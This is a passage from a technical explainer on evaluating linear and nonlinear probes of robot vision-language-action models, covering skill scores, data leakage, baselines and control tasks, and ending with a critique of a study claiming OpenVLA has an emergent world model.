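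If the target doesn't vary, SS_tot is zero and the formula divides by zero. By default, scikit-learn then returns 1 if all the predictions are perfect and 0 otherwise. In one of its documented examples, the targets are all −2 and a single prediction is off by a hundred-millionth, so the score is 0 instead of minus infinity. A 0 from this function can therefore mean that the score was undefined, and a 1 can come from correctly predicting that a fixed object won't move.

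A negative R² therefore means that the probe did worse than the constant guess on these data. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) likewise treats a negative skill score as a sign that the simple reference forecast would be better. A negative score doesn't mean that the network has the relationship backwards, which would show up as a clearly negative correlation. It also doesn't show by itself that the information is absent, because the probe with a quarter of the variance available was expected to score −0.13. The information is more likely to be absent if the probe had far more training examples than activations or a well-chosen penalty, if the test objects resembled the training objects, and if the correlation is also near zero. Even then, the finding would apply only to information in linear form.

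### Yes-or-no targets such as breakage

For a target such as whether a mug breaks, let y be 1 if it breaks and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that the probe gives to breakage. The mean squared error of such forecasts is the Brier score. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, describe how forecasters turn it into the Brier skill score by comparing it with a reference forecast, usually the overall frequency of the event:

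Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts) / (Brier score of the reference).

When the reference always predicts the breakage frequency in the scored data, this equals R². If a fraction q of the drops end in breakage, that reference has a Brier score of q(1 − q).

With 5% breakage, always forecasting 0.05 gives a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A constant forecast of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, so its skill is 1 − 0.25/0.0475, or about −4.3. A constant forecast of 0, which always predicts no breakage, has a skill of about −0.05 even though it is right 95% of the time. Because breakages are rare, a researcher may train the probe on equal numbers of broken and intact mugs. A probe that learns nothing from such data will output about 0.5 for every drop.

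A probe that learns a lot can have the same problem. Suppose it outputs 0.8 for every drop that ends in breakage and 0.4 for every other drop. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its Brier score is 0.05 × 0.2² + 0.95 × 0.4² = 0.154, and its skill is −2.2. Another decomposition by Murphy, from 1973, splits the squared error into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, according to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026). Calibration error is the average squared gap between each probability the probe states and how often breakage follows, which is 0.154 here. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort drops into groups with different breakage rates. Here it's 0.0475, the highest value possible. The skill is resolution minus calibration error, divided by the uncertainty q(1 − q), so poor calibration is what makes it negative here.

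Ranking scores don't measure calibration. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate (the share of breakages that trigger an alarm) against the false alarm rate (the share of harmless drops that trigger one) as the alarm threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen breakage gets a higher output than a randomly chosen harmless drop, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

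A precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against recall, another name for the hit rate. Average precision, a common summary of the curve, is its average height. For an uninformative probe, average precision equals the frequency of the event, which is 0.05 here.

| Probe outputs, with 5% breakage | Brier skill | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
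| Always 0.5 | −4.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 for breakages, 0.4 otherwise | −2.2 | 1 | 1 |

AUROC and precision differ most when the event is rare. If 50 of 1,000 drops end in breakage, a yes-or-no probe with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Its AUROC is 0.85, but its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is only 30%. If 500 of the drops had ended in breakage, the same two rates would give 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones. Precision would rise to 89%, while AUROC would stay at 0.85. AUROC is therefore easier to compare between datasets with different breakage rates, but precision is more useful for deciding whether to stop the robot when the probe predicts a breakage.

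All of these scores can be too high if the data mix groups with different averages. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days of weather on each of two imaginary islands where the weather is impossible to forecast. Each forecast was a random draw from the island's own climate, so it contained no information except which island it was for. When the two climates were the same, the scores correctly showed no skill. As the climates moved apart, the Brier skill score and the skill score based on AUROC both rose, and with very different climates the forecasts looked nearly perfect.

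A probe that predicts breakage from the material alone benefits in the same way. If half the drops involve ceramic objects and half steel ones, with breakage rates of 90% and 10%, a probe that outputs 0.9 for ceramic and 0.1 for steel has a Brier skill of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.90. Within either material, its skill is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. The same problem affects numerical targets. If a bowl ends up at an average height of 0 cm in one task and 10 cm in another, with a standard deviation of 1 cm within each task, a probe that only identifies the task and predicts its average height has an R² of 25/26, or 0.96. Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each group separately. If a single number is needed, one can average the skill scores computed within each group.

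### One score for many targets

A probe often predicts several numbers at once, such as an object's position along three axes, or hundreds of numbers that describe a scene. Each of these targets has its own R², and scikit-learn takes their plain average by default. It can also weight each target's R² by that target's variance, which is the same as adding up SS_res and SS_tot over all targets before dividing.

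The choice between a plain average and one weighted by variance can change the sign of the average R². Suppose a bowl's sideways position has a variance of 100 and an R² of 0.9, and its height has a variance of 1 and an R² of −3. The plain average is −1.05 and the weighted average is 0.86. Even with many targets, one bad score can make the plain average negative. If 99 targets score 0.5 and one nearly constant target scores −60, the plain average is −0.105.

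Weighting by variance prevents this, but it lets the most variable targets dominate, and it depends on the units. Recording the bowl's height in millimetres instead of centimetres, while keeping its sideways position in centimetres, would multiply the weight on height by 100. A target that never varies gets a weight of zero, whereas in the plain average it contributes scikit-learn's replacement score of 0 or 1. It's safer to publish the separate scores, or at least their median and range, next to any average.

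### Why a small positive score may be near the ceiling

Some of what happens to a dropped mug is unpredictable from anything the robot can observe. Call the best possible prediction given the available information μ, and let σ² be the average squared gap between μ and what actually happens. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) restates a classical result for this situation: a predictor's mean squared error is exactly σ² plus its average squared distance from μ. Even a predictor that always outputs μ still has an error of σ², so when the scored data are plentiful,

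highest achievable R² = 1 − σ²/s_y².

Suppose a dropped mug's resting place has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the best possible prediction still has errors with a standard deviation of 9.5 cm because of how the mug bounces. The highest achievable R-squared is then 1 − 90.25/100, or about 0.10, so a probe that scores 0.08 has captured about four fifths of the predictable variance.

The highest possible score is often lower for rare yes-or-no events. If half the drops have a 2% chance of breakage and the other half have an 8% chance, 5% break overall. A probe that gives the exact risk for every drop has a Brier skill of 0.0009/0.0475, or 0.019, and an AUROC of 0.66. No other probe could do better with the same information. This probe correctly identifies the drops that are four times as risky as the others, so its low Brier skill doesn't mean it failed.

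In a simulator, researchers can estimate σ² by restoring the same state many times, letting the random parts of the system vary, and measuring how much the outcomes differ. This gives the ceiling for a predictor given the complete state. The ceiling is lower for a robot model that receives only images, because images leave out part of the state. For example, the hidden weight of Xu's milk carton counts as noise for the network until the robot touches the carton. Repeating one simulated state won't show how much lower the ceiling is for such a model.

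Limited training data also keeps probes below the ceiling. Tipton estimates that all 1,821 smartphone measures together explain about 22% of the variance in sociability in the population, which is the ceiling for a linear formula with unlimited data. Ridge regression fitted to 620 people had a held-out score of 0.088, and a larger study would get closer to the ceiling.

A score such as 0.03 may therefore be close to the best possible result, or it may be due to chance. Hawinkel and colleagues derive a standard error for the held-out R², which can be used to test whether a small positive score is distinguishable from zero. The formula assumes independent examples, so applying it to every frame of a few rollouts would make the score look far more certain than it is.

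## How to train and check a probe for action outcomes

To train a probe for an outcome such as breakage, a researcher records a robot model's activations before anything happens to the object and labels them with the outcome. Training is quick. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their probes in under five minutes on one graphics processor. The meaning of the score depends mostly on how the researcher collects and splits the data, and on which baselines the researcher compares the probe with.

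### Collecting and labelling rollouts

The rollouts must include both successes and failures, but a good robot model rarely drops anything. Researchers can keep the failures it does produce, as Zhang and colleagues did in their set of 1,400 rollouts. To label the outcomes of several candidate actions, they can restore the simulator to the same state before each one, as Jeong and colleagues did. The activations come from the frame before the action, so they are identical for every candidate.

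Objects in most robot simulators are rigid and never shatter, so labeling breakage requires an added rule. For gripping, *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026) gives each object a damage threshold and counts an attempt as damaging if the grip exceeds it. For drops, the researcher could give each object a breaking energy and compare it with the energy on landing.

Labels should also match the simulator's physics. For images of real robots, Xu used GPT-4.1's judgments to rank objects by mass. For LIBERO, where mass depends only on volume, Xu replaced those judgments with the simulator's own values. With GPT-4.1's labels, a probe could have scored badly even if the network correctly encoded the masses the robot had been lifting.

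### Choosing the horizon, layer, tokens and penalty

The horizon K, the number of steps between a frame and its label, has to be long enough for the outcome to happen. With K = 1, a mug the robot has just dropped is still in the air, so the label would nearly always be "intact". A very long horizon leaves time for unrelated events to affect the outcome. Molinari and colleagues tried 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps. Frames in the last K steps of a rollout have no label, so the researcher must either drop them or assume the final state persists.

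For numerical targets, predicting the change is usually better than predicting the future value. Suppose a bowl's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm across the data, but the bowl typically moves only 1 cm in K steps. A probe that reads the present position and predicts no movement would have an R-squared of about 0.99 for the future position.

OpenVLA has 33 sets of hidden activations, so with five groups of tokens and four horizons there are 660 possible probes. If the activations contained nothing relevant, about 33 of these would still pass a 5% significance test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis found "responses" to photographs in the brain scan of a dead fish. The paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated significantly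 (at the 5% level) with whether the review was positive, but these correlations were no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The usual solution is to divide the data into training, validation and test sets. The researcher fits every candidate probe on the training set with a range of ridge penalties, then keeps the layer, tokens and penalty that score best on the validation set. The researcher scores the chosen probe only once on the test set, because changing the probe after seeing that score would make the test set a second validation set. If the activations need rescaling, the means and standard deviations should come from the training set only. Xu had few objects, so he chose the layer by cross-validation within the training objects, fitting on one half, scoring on the other, and then swapping the halves.

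### Why neighbouring frames must stay together

Frames taken a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical. If a researcher assigns 80% of frames to training at random, about 96% of test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training set, usually with the same label. The probe can then score well by identifying which rollout a frame comes from, perhaps from the bowl's position, and repeating that rollout's label.

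Research on brain recordings has the same problem. To isolate it, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put electrodes on ten watermelons in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*. They cut the recordings into blocks and labelled the blocks as if they came from an experiment on emotions. When pieces of the same block were in both the training and test sets, a small neural network got 88.7% of the labels right, against 25% for guessing. When whole blocks were held out for testing, it got 24.7%.

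*CoupleFlow* (2026) measures the effect for decoders that infer from brain activity which speaker a person is listening to. Accuracy rose by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points when the training and test sets contained pieces of the same trials. It rose by at most 2.0 points when the sets shared stories but not trials, so the inflation came mainly from shared recordings rather than shared stories.

Splitting each rollout into an earlier training part and a later test part isn't enough either. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for predicting brain scans, found lower scores when it split data into continuous stretches of time than when it split randomly, and trimming the data at the boundaries lowered the scores further. If a probe predicts outcomes K frames ahead, the last K training frames also get their labels from the test period. Keeping each rollout entirely in one set avoids both problems.

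### What splits by episode, object and task test

| Split | What is new in the test set | What the probe could still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| By episode | The particular attempt | The usual outcome for each familiar object or task |
| By object | The objects | Traits that the new objects share with the old ones, such as material |
| By task | The instruction, and often the scene and movements | Patterns common to all tasks, such as failures looking cluttered |

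Zhang and colleagues' probes for task success show how much the choice matters.

| Benchmark and model | R-squared, split by episode | R-squared, split by task |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| CALVIN, OpenVLA | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| RobotWin, π0.5 | 0.87 | −0.85 |

The RobotWin probe ranked frames from new tasks only slightly better than chance, with a rank correlation of 0.11, so correcting its scale and offset wouldn't have made its predictions accurate. The decline may have been smaller on LIBERO-Goal because that suite, as *Let It Be Simple* (2026) points out, uses the same scene for every task, so a "new task" there means a new instruction in a familiar kitchen.

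For a claim about physical outcomes, the split by object is usually the most informative. If the probe compares pairs of objects, both objects in a test pair should be new to the probe, as they were in Xu's test pairs. The robot model may still have seen them many times in training.

### Shuffled labels and resampled episodes

A permutation test measures how well the same procedure would score if the activations were unrelated to the labels. The researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probe, records its score and repeats this many times. If k of N shuffled probes score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 1/101, or about 0.01.

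The shuffle should move labels between whole episodes. Shuffling single frames destroys the smoothness of the labels over time, which makes the real result look more exceptional than it is. Shuffling by episode also helps detect leakage. If neighbouring frames are in both the training and test sets, even a probe trained on shuffled labels will score well, as it did on the watermelons.

A permutation test can't rule out shortcuts. A probe that predicts breakage from the material alone passes easily, because shuffling the outcomes also removes the link between material and breakage.

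More selective shuffles can isolate a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a hidden state's label depended partly on its position in a language model's chain of reasoning. One control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so a probe could still use position to predict the label, but nothing else. The real probes had a higher AUROC than this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. A second control gave each position its own random label, to measure how easily a probe can read position alone. For a robot, the equivalent of position is the time step within a task.

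Confidence intervals also need to be based on whole episodes rather than individual frames. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws episodes from the test set with replacement, recomputes the score on all their frames, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Suppose a test set has 100 episodes of 150 frames, and the errors of any two frames in an episode have a correlation of 0.5. The 15,000 frames then give an estimate of the average error only as precise as one from about 200 independent frames (15,000/(1 + 149 × 0.5)). An interval computed as if all frames were independent would be nearly nine times too narrow.

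Some researchers resample short blocks of frames instead. Molinari and colleagues set the block length to the cube root of the number of frames. For a test set of their size, that is about 13 steps, while their episodes average 167. Resampling blocks this short doesn't account for similarity that lasts the whole episode, such as the position of the camera. When the test set consists of new objects, researchers should resample objects, because all the drops of one mug are likely to share the same error.

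### Baselines that a probe should beat

Each baseline is a probe that predicts the same target from something simpler than the trained model's activations, using the same data split and tuning.

| Baseline reads | Explanation ruled out if the real probe scores clearly higher |
|---|---|
| Task and elapsed time | Some tasks, or later moments, more often end in the outcome |
| Robot pose | The position of the arm and gripper already predicts the outcome |
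| Image features | The outcome is equally easy to read from the picture |
| Activations of a randomly initialised network | The architecture preserves the input well enough without any learning |

A single baseline should include both task and time. One task may be harmless early on and risky at the end, while another has the reverse pattern, and separate baselines for task and time would miss both patterns. Comparing only frames from the same task and time step controls for these patterns in a similar way.

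The pose baseline is especially important on LIBERO. *Let It Be Simple* tested a policy that received no measurements of the robot's joints and gripper. On recorded demonstrations, this policy matched the demonstrators' movements about as accurately as the full policy, because the fixed scenes let it estimate the arm's state from the image. A probe of visual activations can also estimate the arm's state, and then use the arm's height to predict a hard landing.

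Image features can be coarse pixels, the output of the robot model's own vision encoder, or the output of a general vision model trained without robot actions, such as DINOv2. On LIBERO-Goal, with the data split by episode, Zhang and colleagues got an R-squared of 0.74 from π0.5, 0.69 from DINOv2, and 0.20 from pose alone. So pose doesn't explain π0.5's result, but a general vision model comes close to matching it.

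For the random network, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, keeping the same architecture, and repeats the whole procedure, ideally with several random draws. In the film-review example, a probe of the random model predicted sentiment better than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends testing whether a trained network beats its randomised versions, since even a score far above chance can be no better than the score from a random network. It also suggests randomising only some blocks. For instance, randomising a VLA model's language layers while keeping its trained vision encoder would show what the trained language layers add.

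### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many weights can memorise its training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with a control task, whose labels a probe can learn only by memorising them. The real task was to decode each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from a language model's representations. The control task gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag the same in every sentence. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

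| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same, with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe scores 0.1 points higher on the real task but is far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model.

The equivalent control task for breakage would give each object a random label, "breaks" or "survives", for all its drops. With 40 objects and 4,096 activations, even a linear probe could probably learn 40 arbitrary labels, so selectivity would be poor if the same objects were in the training and test sets. If the test objects are all new, every probe's control score is at chance, because the training data contains no information about their random labels. Hewitt and Liang note that, apart from lucky guesses,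 control accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also occur in training. Holding out whole objects therefore deals with memorisation more directly than selectivity does.

A probe that predicts breakage from material alone can be highly selective, so high selectivity does not by itself show that the model encodes the outcome of an action. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, overstates this evidence by taking it to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the target.

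Low selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that scored 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The method can score high because the activations contain each word's identity, and the random tag depends only on that identity. A high control score can therefore result from activations that make word identity easy to read, as well as from a powerful probe.

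### Linear or nonlinear probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the target T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the target, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected log loss on new data is never below H(T | R), so H(T) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information. If half of all drops end in breakage, H(T) is 1 bit. A linear probe with a loss of 0.7 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.3 bits about breakage, and a nonlinear one with a loss of 0.4 bits raises this to at least 0.6. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the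 task and activations that encode the answer.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that a language model's activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. Someone who only wanted to measure how much information is present could therefore study the input and ignore the network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better definition of how easy information is to extract.

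A linear probe crudely measures how easily information can be extracted from a model. If a robot model encodes only a mug's mass and height, a small neural network used as a probe can multiply the two to predict breakage, even though the robot model never did. But using only linear probes can miss real structure, as they did in early work on Othello.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe or learn the probe. A more complicated probe therefore scores better only if it shortens the encoding of the labels by more than the extra bits it requires.

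For robot models, it seems best to report both a linear and a nonlinear probe, each run on the model's activations and on image features. If the nonlinear probe does as well on image features as on the activations, it is probably computing the outcome itself. If it does much better on the activations, the network has made something about the outcome easier to extract, though not in linear form.

### When a failed probe is evidence that information is missing

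A low score could be due to the probe, the data or the target. It becomes evidence about the network when the following conditions hold together:

- **A positive control succeeds.** The same procedure decodes something known to be present, such as the gripper's height. The control should resemble the target: decoding a large, ever-changing quantity doesn't show that the probe could have found a rare yes-or-no event.
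- **The score has levelled off with more data.** If it is still rising as the researcher adds training objects, the probe may simply need more of them.
- **Other layers, other tokens and a nonlinear probe also fail.** Pooling can dilute information about a small object, and a linear probe misses a product of two quantities.
- **The true physical state predicts the outcome.** A probe that reads the simulator's values for mass, height and breaking energy should score well. If it doesn't, the outcome may be random or the labels wrong.

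Even then, the information may have been missing from the robot model's input, for example if a carton's weight wasn't visible. The activations would still lack the information, but that wouldn't be a failure of the network.

*Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) comes close to meeting these conditions for a different question: whether VLA models that receive two successive frames retain anything from the earlier frame that the current one lacks. In Octo-Small, a model with 27 million parameters, linear probes decoded the earlier scene with an R-squared of 0.39. Liao and Cao then subtracted the part of the earlier scene that can be predicted from the current frame and probed for the remainder. The best of 81 combinations of layer, pooling, target and penalty scored 0.019. This low score is more convincing because choosing the best of 81 favours a positive result. The results for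 two other models were 0.015 and −0.011.

The 0.39 is a weak positive control. It shows that the probing procedure works in general, but the remainder is a much smaller and probably noisier target. The probes were also linear, so Liao and Cao limit their claim, noting that a model might still store something more abstract about the past, such as its progress through the task.

### An illustrative drop test

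The following design is an illustration with invented numbers. It tests whether a VLA model's activations contain the answer to "would this object break if the gripper opened now?"

The simulator has 40 objects, and each one's breaking energy fits its visible shape and material, so the model might be able to estimate it. Dividing that energy by the object's weight gives its breaking height. The breaking heights range from 0.1 to 0.5 m, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The robot holds each object at 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2 times its own breaking height. For a mug that breaks above 0.34 m, the heights run from 0.17 to 0.68 m. With five camera angles and positions for each height, this makes 1,200 drops. For each drop, the researcher records the model's activations, then opens the gripper and labels the result.

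Every object breaks in half its drops, so knowing the object or its material gives an AUROC of only 0.5. A probe that reads height alone would still have an AUROC of about 0.84, because the highest drops all involve sturdy objects above their breaking height and the lowest all involve fragile objects below theirs. The researcher should therefore also score the probe on pairs of drops from nearly the same height, only one of which breaks the object. Height alone predicts the outcomes in those pairs no better than chance.

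The objects form five groups of eight. Each group serves once as the test set while the other 32 objects provide the training and validation data, so every drop gets one test prediction from a probe fitted without data from its object. Resampling the 40 objects gives the confidence interval. As a positive control, the same procedure decodes whether the object is more than 22 cm above the floor, which is true in about half the drops. Refitting with 8, 16, 24 and 32 training objects shows whether the score has levelled off.

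The scores in the table are AUROCs on new objects. The baseline column gives the better score of two probes, one linear and one nonlinear, that take image features and the height as input.

| True state | Baseline | Linear probe of activations | Nonlinear probe of activations | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | The labels or the simulation are at fault, and the test says nothing about the network |
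| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.60 | The activations seem to lack even the height, so check the positive control before concluding anything |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | The probes find height but not which objects are fragile; if the conditions for a failed probe hold, that information is probably missing |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | The outcome is predictable, but equally so from the picture and the height |
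| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.95 | The network makes the ingredients easier to extract, but not in a form that a linear probe can combine |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 | The network makes the outcome linearly decodable, provided that a randomly initialised network scores lower |

If the linear probe scored 0.95 on new drops of familiar objects but only 0.84 on new objects, it would have learned each object's breaking height separately. Even the last row doesn't show whether the network had combined height and fragility, because a linear probe can add the two itself.

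All these labels concern a single action. To test whether predictions change with the action, the researcher could add labels for "lower the object by 10 cm, then open the gripper" and fit a second probe to them. The two labels differ only for objects held less than 10 cm above their breaking height, so the researcher would score only those drops.

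## The OpenVLA study that predicted changes in the scene

In September 2025, Molinari and colleagues used probes to look for a world model in OpenVLA, an internal representation that predicts how a scene changes in response to actions. Their best probes explained between half and two thirds of the variance in how OpenVLA's encoding of the camera image would change over the next 30 steps. Probes of OpenVLA's hidden activations also did better than probes of its encoded input, and the team concluded that OpenVLA has an emergent world model. The scores are good evidence that the activations help predict what happens next in ordinary episodes, but much weaker evidence that OpenVLA predicts the effects of actions, because the team never compared different actions from the same state.

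### Predicting a change in the scene embedding

The study used 400 LIBERO episodes, totaling 66,931 steps, from the spatial, object, goal and long suites. At each step, the team recorded the language model's activations at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 and averaged them over tokens, producing 4,096 numbers per layer.

The target came from the model too. The scene embedding e_t is the average of the patch vectors that OpenVLA's vision encoder produces for a camera image. The probes had to predict

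Δe = e_(t+K) − e_t,

the change in the scene embedding K steps later, for K = 1, 3, 10 and 30. At LIBERO's 20 steps per second, 30 steps last 1.5 seconds. This target needs no labels, because the later image supplies the answer.

The team had the probe predict the change in the embedding because a probe could score well on the later embedding by copying the present one. They also drew on earlier work with word and image embeddings, in which the difference between two vectors represents how the two words or images differ.

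Molinari and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a linear probe to work. The Koopman operator takes any function of a system's present state, such as the height of a mug, and returns that function's value K steps later. The operator is linear even when the physics is nonlinear. Their theorem states that an estimate of this operator from data becomes exact as the number of recorded frames and the number of functions describing the state both grow without limit. The proof bounds the errors caused by limited data and by a limited set of functions, then shows that both go to zero.

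The theorem assumes that the system is ergodic, which roughly means that one long run visits every kind of state in the right proportions. A LIBERO episode ends once the bowl is on the plate, so the assumption could only hold for a long series of episodes with resets. The theorem also doesn't establish that OpenVLA's activations are a good set of functions, since it could be applied just as well to functions of the raw pixels.

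### The scores and why they rise with the horizon

The table gives the R-squared of the best probe for each suite and horizon on test data, with its training score in brackets.

| Suite | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 (0.14) | 0.16 (0.26) | 0.33 (0.48) | 0.52 (0.68) |
| Goal | 0.11 (0.19) | 0.21 (0.35) | 0.43 (0.58) | 0.52 (0.68) |
| Object | 0.18 (0.24) | 0.32 (0.45) | 0.55 (0.66) | 0.67 (0.77) |
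| Spatial | 0.14 (0.20) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.47 (0.58) | 0.62 (0.71) |

Linear probes had the best score in all 16 cases. Layer 7 always gave the best score for changes over one step, and layer 15 or 22 did for changes over 30 steps. Layer 30 never gave the best score. The team therefore concludes that the world model is in the middle layers, though they probed only four of the 32 layers.

To explain why the score rose with K, the study used Allan variance, a measure from the study of clocks and gyroscopes that shows how much of a signal is random jitter at each time scale. The embedding's change over one step was mostly noise, and the share of signal grew over longer periods. This explanation is plausible, and it means that a score of 0.09 at one step may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

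But some of the rise is built into the target. A gripper that is unusually far to the left will probably be further right later on, simply because most positions are further right. Suppose a number in the embedding has the same mean and variance at both times, and its values K steps apart have a correlation of ρ. The best linear prediction of the change from the present value alone then has

R² = (1 − ρ)/2.

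This is 0.05 for ρ = 0.9, 0.25 for ρ = 0.5, and 0.5 when the two values are uncorrelated. So R-squared can rise with the horizon even if the probe captures nothing about the dynamics except the tendency to return to average. This effect can't fully explain the scores above 0.5 at 30 steps unless ρ is negative. Probes of the input embedding benefit equally, so it also doesn't explain why probes of the activations did better.

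Scores didn't improve significantly at horizons beyond 30 steps, and they fell beyond about 100 steps. The probes overfit when given a window of past steps. Molinari and colleagues had expected this, since OpenVLA doesn't see past frames.

### What the comparison with input embeddings shows

The main argument that OpenVLA contains a world model is that probes of its activations predicted changes in the scene better than probes of its input embeddings. This comparison is a useful first check, because if the embeddings had done equally well, the language model's layers would have added nothing, and it would be hard to argue that they contain a world model.

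Molinari and colleagues say the result shows that activations contain more predictive information than raw embeddings. But OpenVLA's layers can only make information from the image and the instruction easier for a probe to read, as with Alain and Bengio's image classifiers. For example, a layer that marks whether the gripper is holding the bowl would make the next second easier to predict, even though it describes only the present. The probe would have learned from the recorded episodes what usually happens next.

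The team made the same comparison on an early version of OpenVLA, v0.1, and on versions fine-tuned on LIBERO. In v0.1, probes on the activations often predicted better than probes on the embeddings but sometimes predicted worse, which the team considered little evidence of a world model. In the fine-tuned models, the activations had a smaller advantage than in the main model. The team concluded that a world model develops with more training on diverse robot data, and that narrow data adds little.

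The comparison with v0.1 can't show the effect of more training, because v0.1 is a different model, not an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. According to the OpenVLA team's model card, v0.1 was an early development model trained on 800,000 episodes, compared with 970,000 for the main model. It also used Vicuña v1.5 as its language model instead of Llama 2, and SigLIP as its only vision encoder, while the main model combines SigLIP with DINOv2. Each model's own vision encoder produces the embedding that its probes must predict, so the probes had different targets and their R-squared values aren't comparable across the two models.

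The smaller advantage for the fine-tuned models fits poorly with the world-model interpretation. Researchers fine-tune OpenVLA to adapt it to LIBERO, and one might expect a model that controls these scenes better to predict them better too. Molinari and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to narrow training data. Other possible explanations are that a fine-tuned model needs less information about the scene in general, or that fine-tuning changed the embeddings.

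### Linear against nonlinear probes

The team also compared linear probes with small neural networks in 48 settings. The linear probe scored higher in 42 of them, and the difference was significant at the 95% level in 13. In the other 35 settings, neither scored significantly higher. The team sees this as some support for the idea that OpenVLA encodes state transitions linearly.

Overfitting seems a likelier explanation. The neural networks had a hidden layer twice as wide as the input, so their first layer alone had about 34 million weights (4,096 × 8,192). The 70% of the data used for training came to only about 11,700 frames per suite on average. Molinari and colleagues acknowledge that 400 episodes may have put the neural networks at a disadvantage. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment on OpenVLA-OFT, neural networks predicted the mugs' movements slightly better than linear probes did,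 by up to about 0.03. That result also suggests that most of the relevant structure is linear, but it doesn't suggest that nonlinear probes are worse.

Molinari and colleagues note that they could have trained the probes for longer, but argue that the probes weren't undertrained because training scores were higher than test scores. That gap is a sign of overfitting, but a probe can overfit before it fits the training data as well as it can. With 4,096 inputs and 11,700 independent frames, ordinary least squares would have a training R-squared of about 0.35 even on pure noise. The training scores at one step were only 0.14 to 0.24. Real frames aren't independent, so this comparison is rough, but the probes probably stopped well short of the least-squares solution. Stopping early can improve scores on new data, but it also makes the comparison between linear and nonlinear probes depend on the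 training schedule.

### The permutation tests, the missing intercept and the split

Molinari and colleagues ran permutation tests, which compare a probe with versions fitted to shuffled data, on 123 of 128 OpenVLA probes. The other five didn't have a positive R-squared, and none of them is among the best probes in the table. All 123 passed, and they report an overall p-value below 0.0001.

Selecting only probes with positive scores almost guaranteed that they would pass. None of the shuffled probes showed any predictive ability. If this means that they all scored zero or below, any probe with a positive score beats them all, and only the five excluded probes could have failed. Including those five would hardly change the conclusion, since 123 positive scores out of 128 are very unlikely to be luck. The shuffled probes also used settings tuned for the real data, which gave the real probes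 a small advantage.

A more serious problem is that Molinari and colleagues, in their conclusion, attach the p-value to the claim that activations are more predictive than embeddings. The permutation tests compare activations with shuffled data, so they can only show that the probes found some real association. A probe that detects the stage of the task would also pass them.

The linear probes also had no intercept, which can lower a score when the target's average isn't zero. Suppose a number in the embedding rises by 0.3 standard deviations on average over K steps, perhaps because the arm usually starts high and moves down. A probe that couldn't produce this constant rise would lose about 0.09 in R-squared, as much as the lowest score in the table. The loss would be smaller if some activation had nearly the same value in every frame, because the probe could use it as an intercept. Either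 the activations or the embeddings may contain such a value when the other doesn't, so the missing intercept could also have favoured one side of the main comparison.

The team split the data chronologically, using the first 70% for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing. This avoids most of the leakage that a random split of frames would cause. The team could have split each episode or the whole series of episodes. Splitting the whole series seems more likely, because the last 15% of an average episode is only 25 steps, too short to contain both a frame and its label 30 steps later. In that case, few episodes would be in both the training and test sets. If the episodes were also in order of task, most of the test tasks would be absent from the training set, which would make the scores more impressive than if the tasks were mixed and the probes could rely on having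 seen them in training.

### Could the task stage or the next movement be enough?

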